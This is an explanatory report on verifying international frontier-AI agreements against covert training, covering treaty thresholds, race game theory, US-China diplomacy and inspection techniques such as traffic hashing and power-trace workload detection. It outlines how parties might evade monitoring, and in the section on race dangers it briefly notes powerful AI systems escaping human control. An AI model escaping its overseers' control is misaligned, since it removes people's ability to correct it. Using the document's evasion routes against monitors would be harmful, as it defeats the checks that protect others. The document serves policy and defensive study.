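# Verifying international frontier-AI agreements when a participant is suspected of covert training

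## What would an agreement limit, and what would count as cheating?

An international agreement on frontier AI would restrict how states, and the companies under their laws, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether each party complies. The hard case is covert training, in which a party secretly trains a model that the agreement forbids or requires it to declare, either at a hidden site or under cover of permitted work. No such agreement is in force, so the only terms to examine are those in proposals.

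A "suspected participant" is any party that the others suspect of breaking the agreement. It could be the United States as easily as China, or a third state that hosts large data centres. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race towards AI far beyond human ability. Their paper contains the most detailed draft treaty discussed below.

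### What the limits count

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its behaviour. Training sets these numbers. A computer feeds the model examples, measures the error in its output, adjusts each number slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers start with pre-training on huge datasets, then use post-training to adapt the model to particular tasks or teach it by trial and error. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, doesn't change the numbers. The same chips can both train and run models, so from the road, a building whose chips serve a chatbot's users looks much like one whose chips are training its successor.

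Compute is the processing power that both jobs consume. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Most proposals rest on a FLOP threshold, a limit on the total number of operations that go into training a model. A total says nothing about speed, so proposals also need a unit for the size of a cluster of chips. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, which rates chips against one Nvidia H100, a processor that performs 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI work. The FLOP threshold is like a limit on distance travelled, and the H100-equivalent is like a measure of engine power. Time connects them:

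time to finish a run = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

An agreement could limit compute because a developer can estimate it before training a model, whereas no one can confidently predict what the model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability directly, since capability is what worries people. Compute also requires physical equipment that an inspector can look for, unlike an idea for a better training method, which a researcher can keep in their head. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, leads the manufacture of such chips. An article in War on the Rocks, an outlet on defence and security, adds that the buildings housing the chips need power, cooling and networking on an industrial scale.

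Training compute becomes a worse proxy for capability as researchers find more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a model that takes 9×10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in two years, and a fixed threshold would let it through. Progress can also come in jumps. The same estimates attribute a 7.2-fold saving, or nearly two years of ordinary progress, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If research continues at its historical pace, the threshold has to keep falling. Scher and colleagues think it would eventually reach consumer computers, and they doubt that monitoring those would be feasible or desirable.

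### Warning, slowdown or halt

The least demanding agreement would require advance notice of large training runs without capping their size. In the reference case in War on the Rocks, the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above an agreed quantity of computation on covered chips, and would forbid any such run that its operator had not declared and opened to monitoring. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat under joint control would receive a narrow set of those records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a breach, the secretariat would request managed access, an inspection under rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The two governments would agree beforehand on which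 breaches counted as significant and what the consequences would be.

Such a deal suits rivals who both expect to keep building and would give something up to avoid being surprised, provided neither believes that a short lead could become permanent. A state that expects a lasting and decisive lead gives up part of that advantage by announcing its training runs. The article concedes this, but assumes that a bargain acceptable to both sides exists and examines what monitoring would then involve.

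The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, wants an agreement to require more than notice. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a detailed scenario, offered as a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, while AI development continues under restraint. Commenters on the plan's announcement describe a world in which most progress comes from growing compute while governments deliberately hold back progress in algorithms. One critic there quotes the plan as requiring that the ideas themselves be transparent to the public.

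That choice drew objections from people who also want a slowdown. One wanted penalties for researchers who share new insights with each other. A co-author of the plan replied that this would probably damage the public's ability to assess AI risks, though he was open to it if there were enough political will. Another reader preferred the reverse, tightly limiting the supply of chips while letting algorithms advance slowly, and guessed that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. The dispute matters for verification because inspectors have more hardware to account for every year if the world's stock of chips keeps growing, and each chip they miss becomes more useful to a cheater if algorithms keep improving. The authors also outline a stricter "Plan S", which aims at a much longer stop, and say it might be better than the plan they recommend.

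The MIRI draft of November 2025 proposes a halt. It would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training above 10²³ FLOP. The post-training limit is aimed at models that existed before the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have published the weights of many of them. A treaty could not recall those models, but it could stop people from improving them much. A new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. The developer would have to hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the total compute, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to agree in writing. Training below 10²² FLOP would be unrestricted.

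These figures were strict when Scher and colleagues chose them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, three times the proposed ceiling. The group calls its figures best guesses. In an emergency, it would let the head of the agreement's technical body change a threshold immediately. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it.

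A ceiling on training runs is hard to enforce if a party can hide chips, so the draft also covers hardware. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared site, meaning a data centre that its government has reported and opened to the agreed checks. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until someone certified their destruction. The definition of a cluster is broad enough that three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the threshold.

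Applying the formula above to the draft's thresholds explains the choice of sixteen. The times below assume that chips run at their full theoretical speed. Real runs might reach only half that speed, which would double the times.

| Total compute | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (approval needed above this) | 7 days | 3 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training ceiling) | 10 weeks | 28 hours | 3 hours |
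| 10²⁴ FLOP (training ceiling) | 2 years | 12 days | 28 hours |

Someone with sixteen chips would have to run them continuously for two years or more to exceed the training ceiling, but with a thousand chips it would take only about two weeks. The draft therefore focuses mainly on preventing unregistered clusters from forming, since a training run on a large one could finish before anyone looked into it.

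The draft also restricts research, which neither a warning agreement nor a plain compute cap would do. It acknowledges that this is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argues that if only compute were limited, AI would keep improving through better algorithms. It also says that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and proposes reaching it in stages that begin with confidence-building and transparency.

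### What would count as cheating

Whether an act is a violation depends on which of these agreements the parties signed. Suppose an American company trains a model with 5×10²⁴ FLOP and its government tells China beforehand. Under a warning agreement, this complies as long as the company also accepts the monitoring. Under the MIRI draft, it is a serious breach whatever the company's reasons, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. Still, the covert violations that matter come in three types, which leave different evidence.

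**Undeclared training at a declared site.** Inspectors know about the site and may have counted its chips, but the operator misreports what the chips are doing. It might report that they are all serving existing models while some are training a new one, or declare a small run and let it continue past the threshold. It might also split one large run across several firms or countries so that each piece is small enough to escape notice, which War on the Rocks classes as a problem of accounting and attribution. The useful evidence is the machines' workload, their utilisation and the traffic between them. But a government or company may have good reasons to keep that information private, because the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

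A state could also train a model at a hidden site, using chips that are not on the register. It may have left them out of its declaration or bought them later through smugglers. Others would have to find the chips before they could check what they were being used for. They could look to sales records, power consumption, informants or national technical means, which are a state's own intelligence tools, such as satellites, that need no permission from the state observed. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft makes an unregistered cluster a violation once the registration period has passed, even if the chips are idle. It also lets a party request a challenge inspection of a site it suspects. In the War on the Rocks case, the central offence is the undeclared run, so a hidden cluster is chiefly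 evidence that one may be under way.

A participant could cheat by doing banned research that needs little compute, such as having a small team look for a more efficient training method. This work may never come near a FLOP threshold, and there is no large building to photograph, so verification has to focus on people rather than machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They would also restrict medium-sized runs to an approved list of techniques, so that an unfamiliar method in the training code would be a sign of banned research. This check is the least convincing part of the scheme, at least against a government that never uses its discovery in a run that inspectors can see.

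Under a warning agreement, the same research would be legal, but it would still weaken the agreement because a run small enough to go undeclared could then produce the kind of model the threshold was meant to reveal. It would also make hiding easier, since a site too small to matter under the old method might be large enough under the new one. One reader of Plan A raised this point against a proposal to station Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. The reader argued that if an extremely efficient method were found, both governments would learn of it, and each could then run superintelligent systems without the other's knowledge.

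Detection does not help much when a state announces its withdrawal and openly starts a huge training run. In that case, the MIRI draft relies on export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, stronger measures to disrupt the project.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risk, but not to a verified limit on training. Their first official AI dialogue of 2026 was held in September during trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, he and Donald Trump agreed to establish a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried the Chinese announcement, and the White House described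 the outcome in similar terms.

An incident channel is a kind of hotline that officials could use to explain that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure. That could be valuable in a crisis, but the channel carries only what a government chooses to send. Its scope is also uncertain. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who would staff each end. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. In the same article, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

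Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. That understanding covers how AI is used, not how it is trained. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. At the regional summit in Shenzhen, Trump also declared American opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

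The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. No report of the meeting or of a postponement had surfaced by early December. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reported that the two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal is for principles that many governments might sign, and it does not include a verified limit on training.

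## Why would rivals race if both would rather hold back?

Two governments can both prefer slower AI development and still push ahead, because neither knows whether the other would slow down too. In 2025 an interviewer asked JD Vance, the American vice president, whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of frontier AI became intolerable. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might carry on. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, call this the assurance dilemma, in which a deal could benefit both sides but neither can be sure the other will keep its word.

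A government might also refuse to slow down because it expects to win. Inspectors can do a good deal to ease doubts about whether a rival is holding back, but very little about a government that would rather win than have both sides stop. The prospects for verification therefore depend on which attitude drives the race.

### The security dilemma

No world government can make states keep their promises, so each state looks after its own safety. This creates a problem that the political scientist Robert Jervis described in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows threaten only burglars, but the fleet Britain needed to protect its shipping before the First World War could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a large navy, Britain saw it as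 an offensive weapon. Each country had reason to be alarmed whether or not the other wanted a war.

Jervis argued that two conditions determine how severe the dilemma is. One is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory than to defend one's own. If it is, a state can't afford to wait for clear evidence of a threat. The other is whether observers can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. A fixed line of forts can't invade anybody, so a neighbour can build one without causing much alarm. Together they give four possible worlds:

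| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races, and pressure to strike first | A dilemma, but states can often find compatible policies |
| **Postures look different** | No dilemma; aggression is possible, but others get a warning | Doubly stable |

For AI, the question about offence is whether the first state to build a much more capable system could use it to overpower its rivals before they caught up, and people disagree sharply about that. The question about posture is clearer, because without special monitoring a state can't tell what its rival's data centres are being used for. That puts AI in the top row of the table. A nuclear inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and a bomb needs much higher enrichment than a power station. Computations leave no such physical trace, as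 Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out, and the same chips can do permitted or forbidden work. Even a state that builds data centres purely for commerce therefore gains the means to break an agreement.

Verification is an attempt to give states warning of aggression, which is possible if an aggressor has to acquire things that a peaceful state would not. Jervis noted that this works when the preparations take time and are hard to disguise. Acquiring chips and constructing buildings meets those conditions better than a training run does, since a large cluster could finish a forbidden run within days.

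### Two games that differ by one number

Game theory can distinguish a race driven by doubt from one driven by ambition. Jervis used Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag and all eat well if everyone stays at their post. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing.

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, with higher numbers being better.

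| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best. If each expects the other to restrain, neither gains by switching. But mutual racing is stable too, since a state that stopped on its own would fall from 2 to 0. What A should do depends on p, the probability it gives to B restraining:

expected payoff from restraint = 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

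expected payoff from racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

If p is the probability A assigns to B holding back, restraint does at least as well for A as racing when 4p ≥ p + 2, or p ≥ 2/3. If A thinks B is 60% likely to hold back, A should race, even though mutual restraint is the outcome it most prefers. If B learns of A's doubts, B has more reason to race too.

The two-thirds figure comes from comparing A's payoffs in two cases. If B races, A gets two points less by holding back than by racing (0 instead of 2). If B holds back, A gets one point more by doing the same (4 instead of 3). A therefore needs odds of at least two to one that B will hold back. The worse it is to be left behind, the higher those odds must be. Jervis thought this fear of being exploited was the strongest force behind the security dilemma, and that states able to survive being cheated could wait and see. The American argument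 over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb depended on how dangerous it would be to fall behind. Opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be a catastrophe.

Now raise the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 5 and leave everything else as it was. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma:

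| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing now has an expected payoff of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, which is higher than the 4p from restraint at every probability from zero to one. Even if A were certain that B would restrain, it would race and take 5 instead of 4. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 4. Because no degree of trust would stop them from racing, an agreement has to change the payoffs, either by making restraint worth more or by making racing alone worth less.

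These scores only illustrate the structure, and nobody can simply look up a government's real ones. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines what would push two states into one game or another. In its model, each state either pauses or races towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. The outcome depends on how far apart the states are, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad it would be to lose control of the system, and how uncertain the technology is.

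If both governments think loss of control would be terrible enough, both pause. If they are nearly level and fear loss of control less than losing the race, both race. Between these cases, each will pause if it trusts the other. In a fourth case, the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Anything that reduces the winner's advantage makes a pause easier.

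Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. Their evidence is mostly open letters, expert statements and opinion polls, which are a weak guide to the views of the few officials who would make the decision.

### The case that a race defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They argue that if the assumptions people use to justify racing are true, racing is a mistake. They don't try to establish how powerful superintelligence would be.

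Katzke and Futerman's main assumption is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The technology would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep up with a gradual increase. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or a nuclear-armed rival could still threaten unacceptable retaliation. Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments understand this and care most about survival. They then describe three dangers that a state would have to get through to win.

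**War.** A rival that sees such a project coming has reason to attack or sabotage it before it is finished, even at the risk of a wider war. The leading state would be safe if the rival hadn't noticed what was at stake, but then there would be no race. It could try to hide the project, but that would be very difficult at the scale required. The rival might also hold off because it thought it could win the race, but then the two would be so close that neither had time to spare for safety. Attempted theft by the rival's spies adds to the leader's problems, because it shrinks the lead if it succeeds and makes an attack more tempting if it fails.

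A state that builds an AI system able to defeat every army in the world could lose control of it and be defeated too. The sudden jump in capability that gives the system this power would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it, and racing draws effort away from that work.

**Concentrated power at home.** Whoever controlled the system could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American project could destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend. This is a strong argument to make to Americans who want to beat China for democracy's sake. It would probably be less persuasive to a ruling party that expected to control the system itself.

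If these dangers are large enough, winning the race is worth less than mutual restraint, and a state that trusts its rival has no motive to cheat. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. (Their table gives a trust dilemma only if the first number in each cell belongs to the column player.) The same calculation as before gives 10p ≥ 2p + (1 − p), so a state should hold back if p, the probability that its rival holds back, is at least one-ninth. It should therefore hold back even if it thinks its rival is 85% likely to be cheating. This is why they say that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

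This conclusion depends heavily on the payoff for being left behind, which Katzke and Futerman set only one point below that for a mutual race. But their argument assumes that the loser would be at the winner's mercy, and a government might rate that outcome much lower. Lowering its payoff from 0 to −20 raises the required trust from 11% to 72%. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a mutual race is likely to end in war or loss of control, which would be just as bad as losing to the rival. The argument works for officials who see it that way.

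An example in the same paper suggests that rivals might race anyway. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, and it regards a Chinese victory as at least as bad as losing control. The United States would then go ahead unless it were more than 90% confident that China would hold back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly predicts that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

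### Would a lead be decisive?

The most direct challenge to the trust dilemma comes from a leader who expects to win and stay ahead, as Donald Trump did in September 2026. Asked about calls to slow down, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The next day he phoned the head of Nvidia and called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, according to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit later that month, he said that America would not be "putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of at least a year, perhaps two. He added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

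Taken at face value, these remarks describe the prisoner's dilemma. Trump denies the risk of disaster that is supposed to make mutual restraint attractive, and he puts a very high value on winning. Someone with those views would have no reason to stop, even with proof that China had.

Trump's remarks may not fully reflect his views. He made them shortly before and after a negotiation with Xi, and Jervis observed that a state that shows how much it would gain from cooperation invites the other side to ask for more. Trump also acknowledged that "we can put guardrails" on AI. Other Republican leaders have given a different reason for carrying on. WYSO also reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium on the grounds that China would overtake the United States. Johnson's worry, like Vance's in 2025, is about being the only one to stop, and good verification could in principle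 relieve it.

People still disagree about whether a lead would be decisive. The argument that it would be is that if AI systems took over AI research, each generation could help build the next one faster, and a lead of a few months could grow into a gap that no rival could close. Katzke and Futerman mention this feedback loop as one way the sudden leap might happen. The opposing argument draws on earlier technologies. The machinery of the Industrial Revolution spread gradually through many economies, and a country didn't have to be at the forefront to remain a military power. Secrets also leak, as they did from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union.

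Nuclear weapons are probably the hardest obstacle for a state trying to win an AI race. Jervis pointed out that a state can offset a rival's expensive efforts to gain a disarming first strike by spending much less on protecting its own retaliatory forces. To overpower a country that has missile submarines, for example, an attacker has to find them. A lead of a year or two would be decisive only if AI could overturn this balance in that time, before the other side adapted. There has been no case to test whether it could. A leader who expected the gap to close would have more reason to negotiate limits while still ahead.

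Governments' mistaken belief that the first superintelligence will decide their rivalry could drive a race as hard as a correct one. Before 1914, most European leaders thought that the attacker had the advantage and that the next war would be short and easy. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, but by then the belief had helped push them into the war.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

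Trump is reluctant to "open it up" partly because he wants to protect a lead. But openness about capabilities can also affect how dangerously both sides behave. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this effect with two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a research capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s.

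The better performer is more likely to win. The winner then deploys the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both. A state gets 1 if it wins and the technology works, 1 − η if its rival wins and the technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here η is enmity, or how much a state minds its rival winning.

The effect of information depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. If the states know each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart. The laggard then has little to gain by cutting corners, and the leader can afford to be careful. But they may discover that they are nearly level, and then both have a strong incentive to sacrifice safety. In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins, the leader chooses

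safety = gap in capability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.9 or more allows complete safety. A gap of 0.45 leaves a 50% chance of disaster, and a gap of 0.09 leaves a 90% chance.

When states know only their own strength, a strong state stays fairly careful even if its rival is close behind, because it doesn't know how close the rival is. A weak state takes risks because it assumes it is probably losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, public knowledge becomes riskier once their measure of decisiveness passes about 6. More information then increases danger, which most people in arms control would not expect.

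Two historical cases illustrate how seeing a rival's progress can provoke a race. After the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in October 1957, the United States could see that it was narrowly behind. It sped up its own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and didn't provoke a race.

Secrecy had the opposite effect with long-range missiles. Soviet leaders boasted about their production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. But by 1961 the Americans had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. The United States went on to build more than a thousand by 1965. These cases make the mechanism believable, but the researchers picked them to fit it. The missile case also shows the effect of a false belief as much as that of secrecy.

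In the model, a state that knows it is far behind often gives up and plays safe. That result fits poorly with *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development in a race of at least five rounds with an uncertain end. Falling behind drove them towards the unsafe option. Volunteers in a game are not governments, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a state far behind will give up.

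This matters for what inspectors should reveal under an agreement. The model contains no agreement, so it can't show that verification is harmful, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say that information may help more when states can make their restraint conditional on each other's. Disclosure is most dangerous under a warning agreement, which leaves both sides free to race. A rival that receives advance notice of an enormous training run learns how close the competition is, and if both sides believe that a narrow lead will be decisive, the notice could lead them to race. A check that confirmed only that a party was within an agreed limit would reveal much less.

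### What verification can change

In the stag hunt, verification works by raising trust. Jervis thought that inspection could ease the security dilemma when each side was ready to cooperate if it expected the other to. Even imperfect inspection can help. Suppose A will cooperate only if it thinks the chance that B will comply is at least two-thirds, but it starts out putting that chance at one-half. An inspection then finds no cheating, using a method that catches half of all cheats and never accuses an honest party. Out of 100 such cases, B would be honest in 50 and an uncaught cheat in 25, so A's trust rises to 50 out of 75, which is just enough for it to cooperate. Inspection also gives B less to gain from cheating, because B knows that A will soon compete again if it catches B.

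Weak monitoring could leave both sides racing for longer than either wants. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms. In its model, when the risk of disaster is high compared with the profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms also can't observe each other well, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the others will give up first. Jervis recognised that even perfect inspection can show only what a state is doing now, not what a later government will want.

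In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that knows its rival has stopped will still race, so verification helps only if the cheating it detects is penalized. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, says the aim is to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences bad enough, that complying becomes the rational choice. In the table above, a guaranteed two-point penalty for racing alone would cut its payoff from 5 to 3 and turn the game back into a stag hunt. If detection is uncertain, the penalty has to be larger.

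An agreement could also make restraint more rewarding. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This gives the laggard a reason to comply, but is less attractive to a leader who thinks sharing anything would be a mistake.

Repetition can also make cooperation safer. Jervis argued that states can break a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side risks little at any step and loses future benefits if it cheats. This is a good argument for reaching an AI agreement in stages, provided that there will be another round. If a single successful violation could bring permanent dominance, the threat of ending cooperation afterwards would not deter a state that expected to succeed.

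All of these methods need some outcome that both governments prefer to an unrestrained race. Wagman thinks that the United States and China will not agree on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI, but that neither gains from losing control of its systems or from an AI-enabled biological catastrophe. This common interest is narrow but may be enough. A government that denied sharing even this interest, and was confident of winning, would have no reason to let inspectors in. Inspectors could tell its rivals that it was racing, but they could not give it a reason to stop. It would change its mind only if it saw evidence that its lead was slipping or that its own systems were escaping control, and counting the other side's chips would not show whether it was losing control of its own systems.

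## Can declared data centres be checked without trusting their owner?

The owner of a declared data centre has admitted that it exists and agreed to let inspectors in, but most of the evidence about what the chips have been doing comes from the owner's machines. Rules in the EU, the United States and China already require AI developers to report on their systems, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that such reports are no substitute for outside checks.

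Suppose a site under the MIRI draft, which caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP, declares 10,000 H100s and reports that they only serve existing models. To check the report, inspectors would count and seal the chips, record the work, compare the record with what the chips could have done, rerun a random sample of the work, and test the models at the site. Inspectors could start counting chips now, but no public project has carried out all these steps at a large site.

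### Counting and sealing the chips

Counting the chips in a declared data centre requires people more than new technology. Inspectors would visit the building, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras to show whether anyone moves equipment in or out. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2024 research on verification compares such visits with inspections under the START nuclear weapons treaty, and says that states could begin them almost immediately. Inspectors currently lack permission to enter the buildings.

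Chips could also help to prove their own location. Several servers at known places would send signals to a chip and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means that the chip is nearby. The chip identifies itself with a secret key, but a state with enough resources could extract the key from a present-day chip and use it elsewhere. For now, remote checks can only supplement visits.

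### Recording the work without reading it

Knowing how many chips there are doesn't reveal what they compute. The owner could give inspectors a copy of all the site's traffic, but that would include customers' messages and trade secrets. The owner can instead give them a hash of that copy, which is a short string of characters computed from the file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work out the file from its hash. The owner has then committed to the file's contents without revealing them, and can't substitute another file later.

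*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every data line in or out of the site. The gateway would hash all the traffic and send the inspectors only the hashes, while the owner kept the traffic itself. The inspectors could later pick any hash and demand the matching data, which would go to a closed facility to be checked without their seeing it. An owner who couldn't produce data with the same hash would fail the check.

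The gateway is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the site, but it doesn't directly prevent that work from happening inside. Amodo, a British engineering firm, is therefore experimenting with a way to prove that a machine has wiped its memory. Inspectors send the machine a random starting value, from which it computes enough data to fill its whole memory. They then ask for the contents of random locations and allow too little time to recompute them. A machine that had kept other data in those locations couldn't reply in time.

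Amodo's *Memory Wipes* reports tests on H200 hardware that assumed a limit of one millisecond. The main processor could do about 41,000 steps of the calculation in that time, so the engineers arranged the data to make replacing a missing value take at least 65,536 steps. They estimate that wiping one tray of a GB200, a newer Nvidia system, would take 43 minutes, excluding its disks. Wiping a GB200 system with its disks could take about 24 hours. Data centres would probably have to keep their storage separate from their AI chips to do this often.

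### Does the recorded work add up?

Compute accounting compares the work a site declares with the work its chips could have done. For the customers of cloud providers, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) multiplies the chips' peak speed by their utilisation (the fraction of that speed they actually reach), the seconds they were active and the number of chips. If the 10,000 H100s in the example run at 40% of their peak for 30 days, the total is

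990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 10,000 ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

The declared work should add up to about the same figure. If it falls short by a tenth, about 10²⁴ FLOP is missing, enough for a training run at the draft's ceiling. An owner who leaves a forbidden run out of the record therefore creates a shortfall. The owner could cover it by declaring invented work, but a random recheck may find the false entries, so neither check is much use without the other.

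The accounts depend on the utilisation figure, and inspectors can't take the owner's word for it. They could estimate it from the site's power consumption, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the modelling needed for this among the field's open problems. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target of 10% error or less for estimating computation from power. At the example site, a steady 10% error could hide a whole training run at the ceiling, and at a site with 100,000 chips, a 1% error could hide one. Accounting can reveal a large diversion of computing power, but to detect smaller ones, inspectors need to know what kind of work the chips are doing.

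A chip's electric current offers some evidence of whether it is doing the work its owner declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single H200 GPU and recorded the current during 23.4 hours of idling, training and serving. Kimpson built the detector using only recordings of permitted work, and it flagged anything that looked different, so it didn't rely on predicting how a cheat might disguise training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. Run continuously, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

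Kimpson compares this with two other studies from 2026, whose detectors used labelled examples of training. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98%. In both studies, detection dropped sharply against some disguises that were not in the examples, in one case to 43%.

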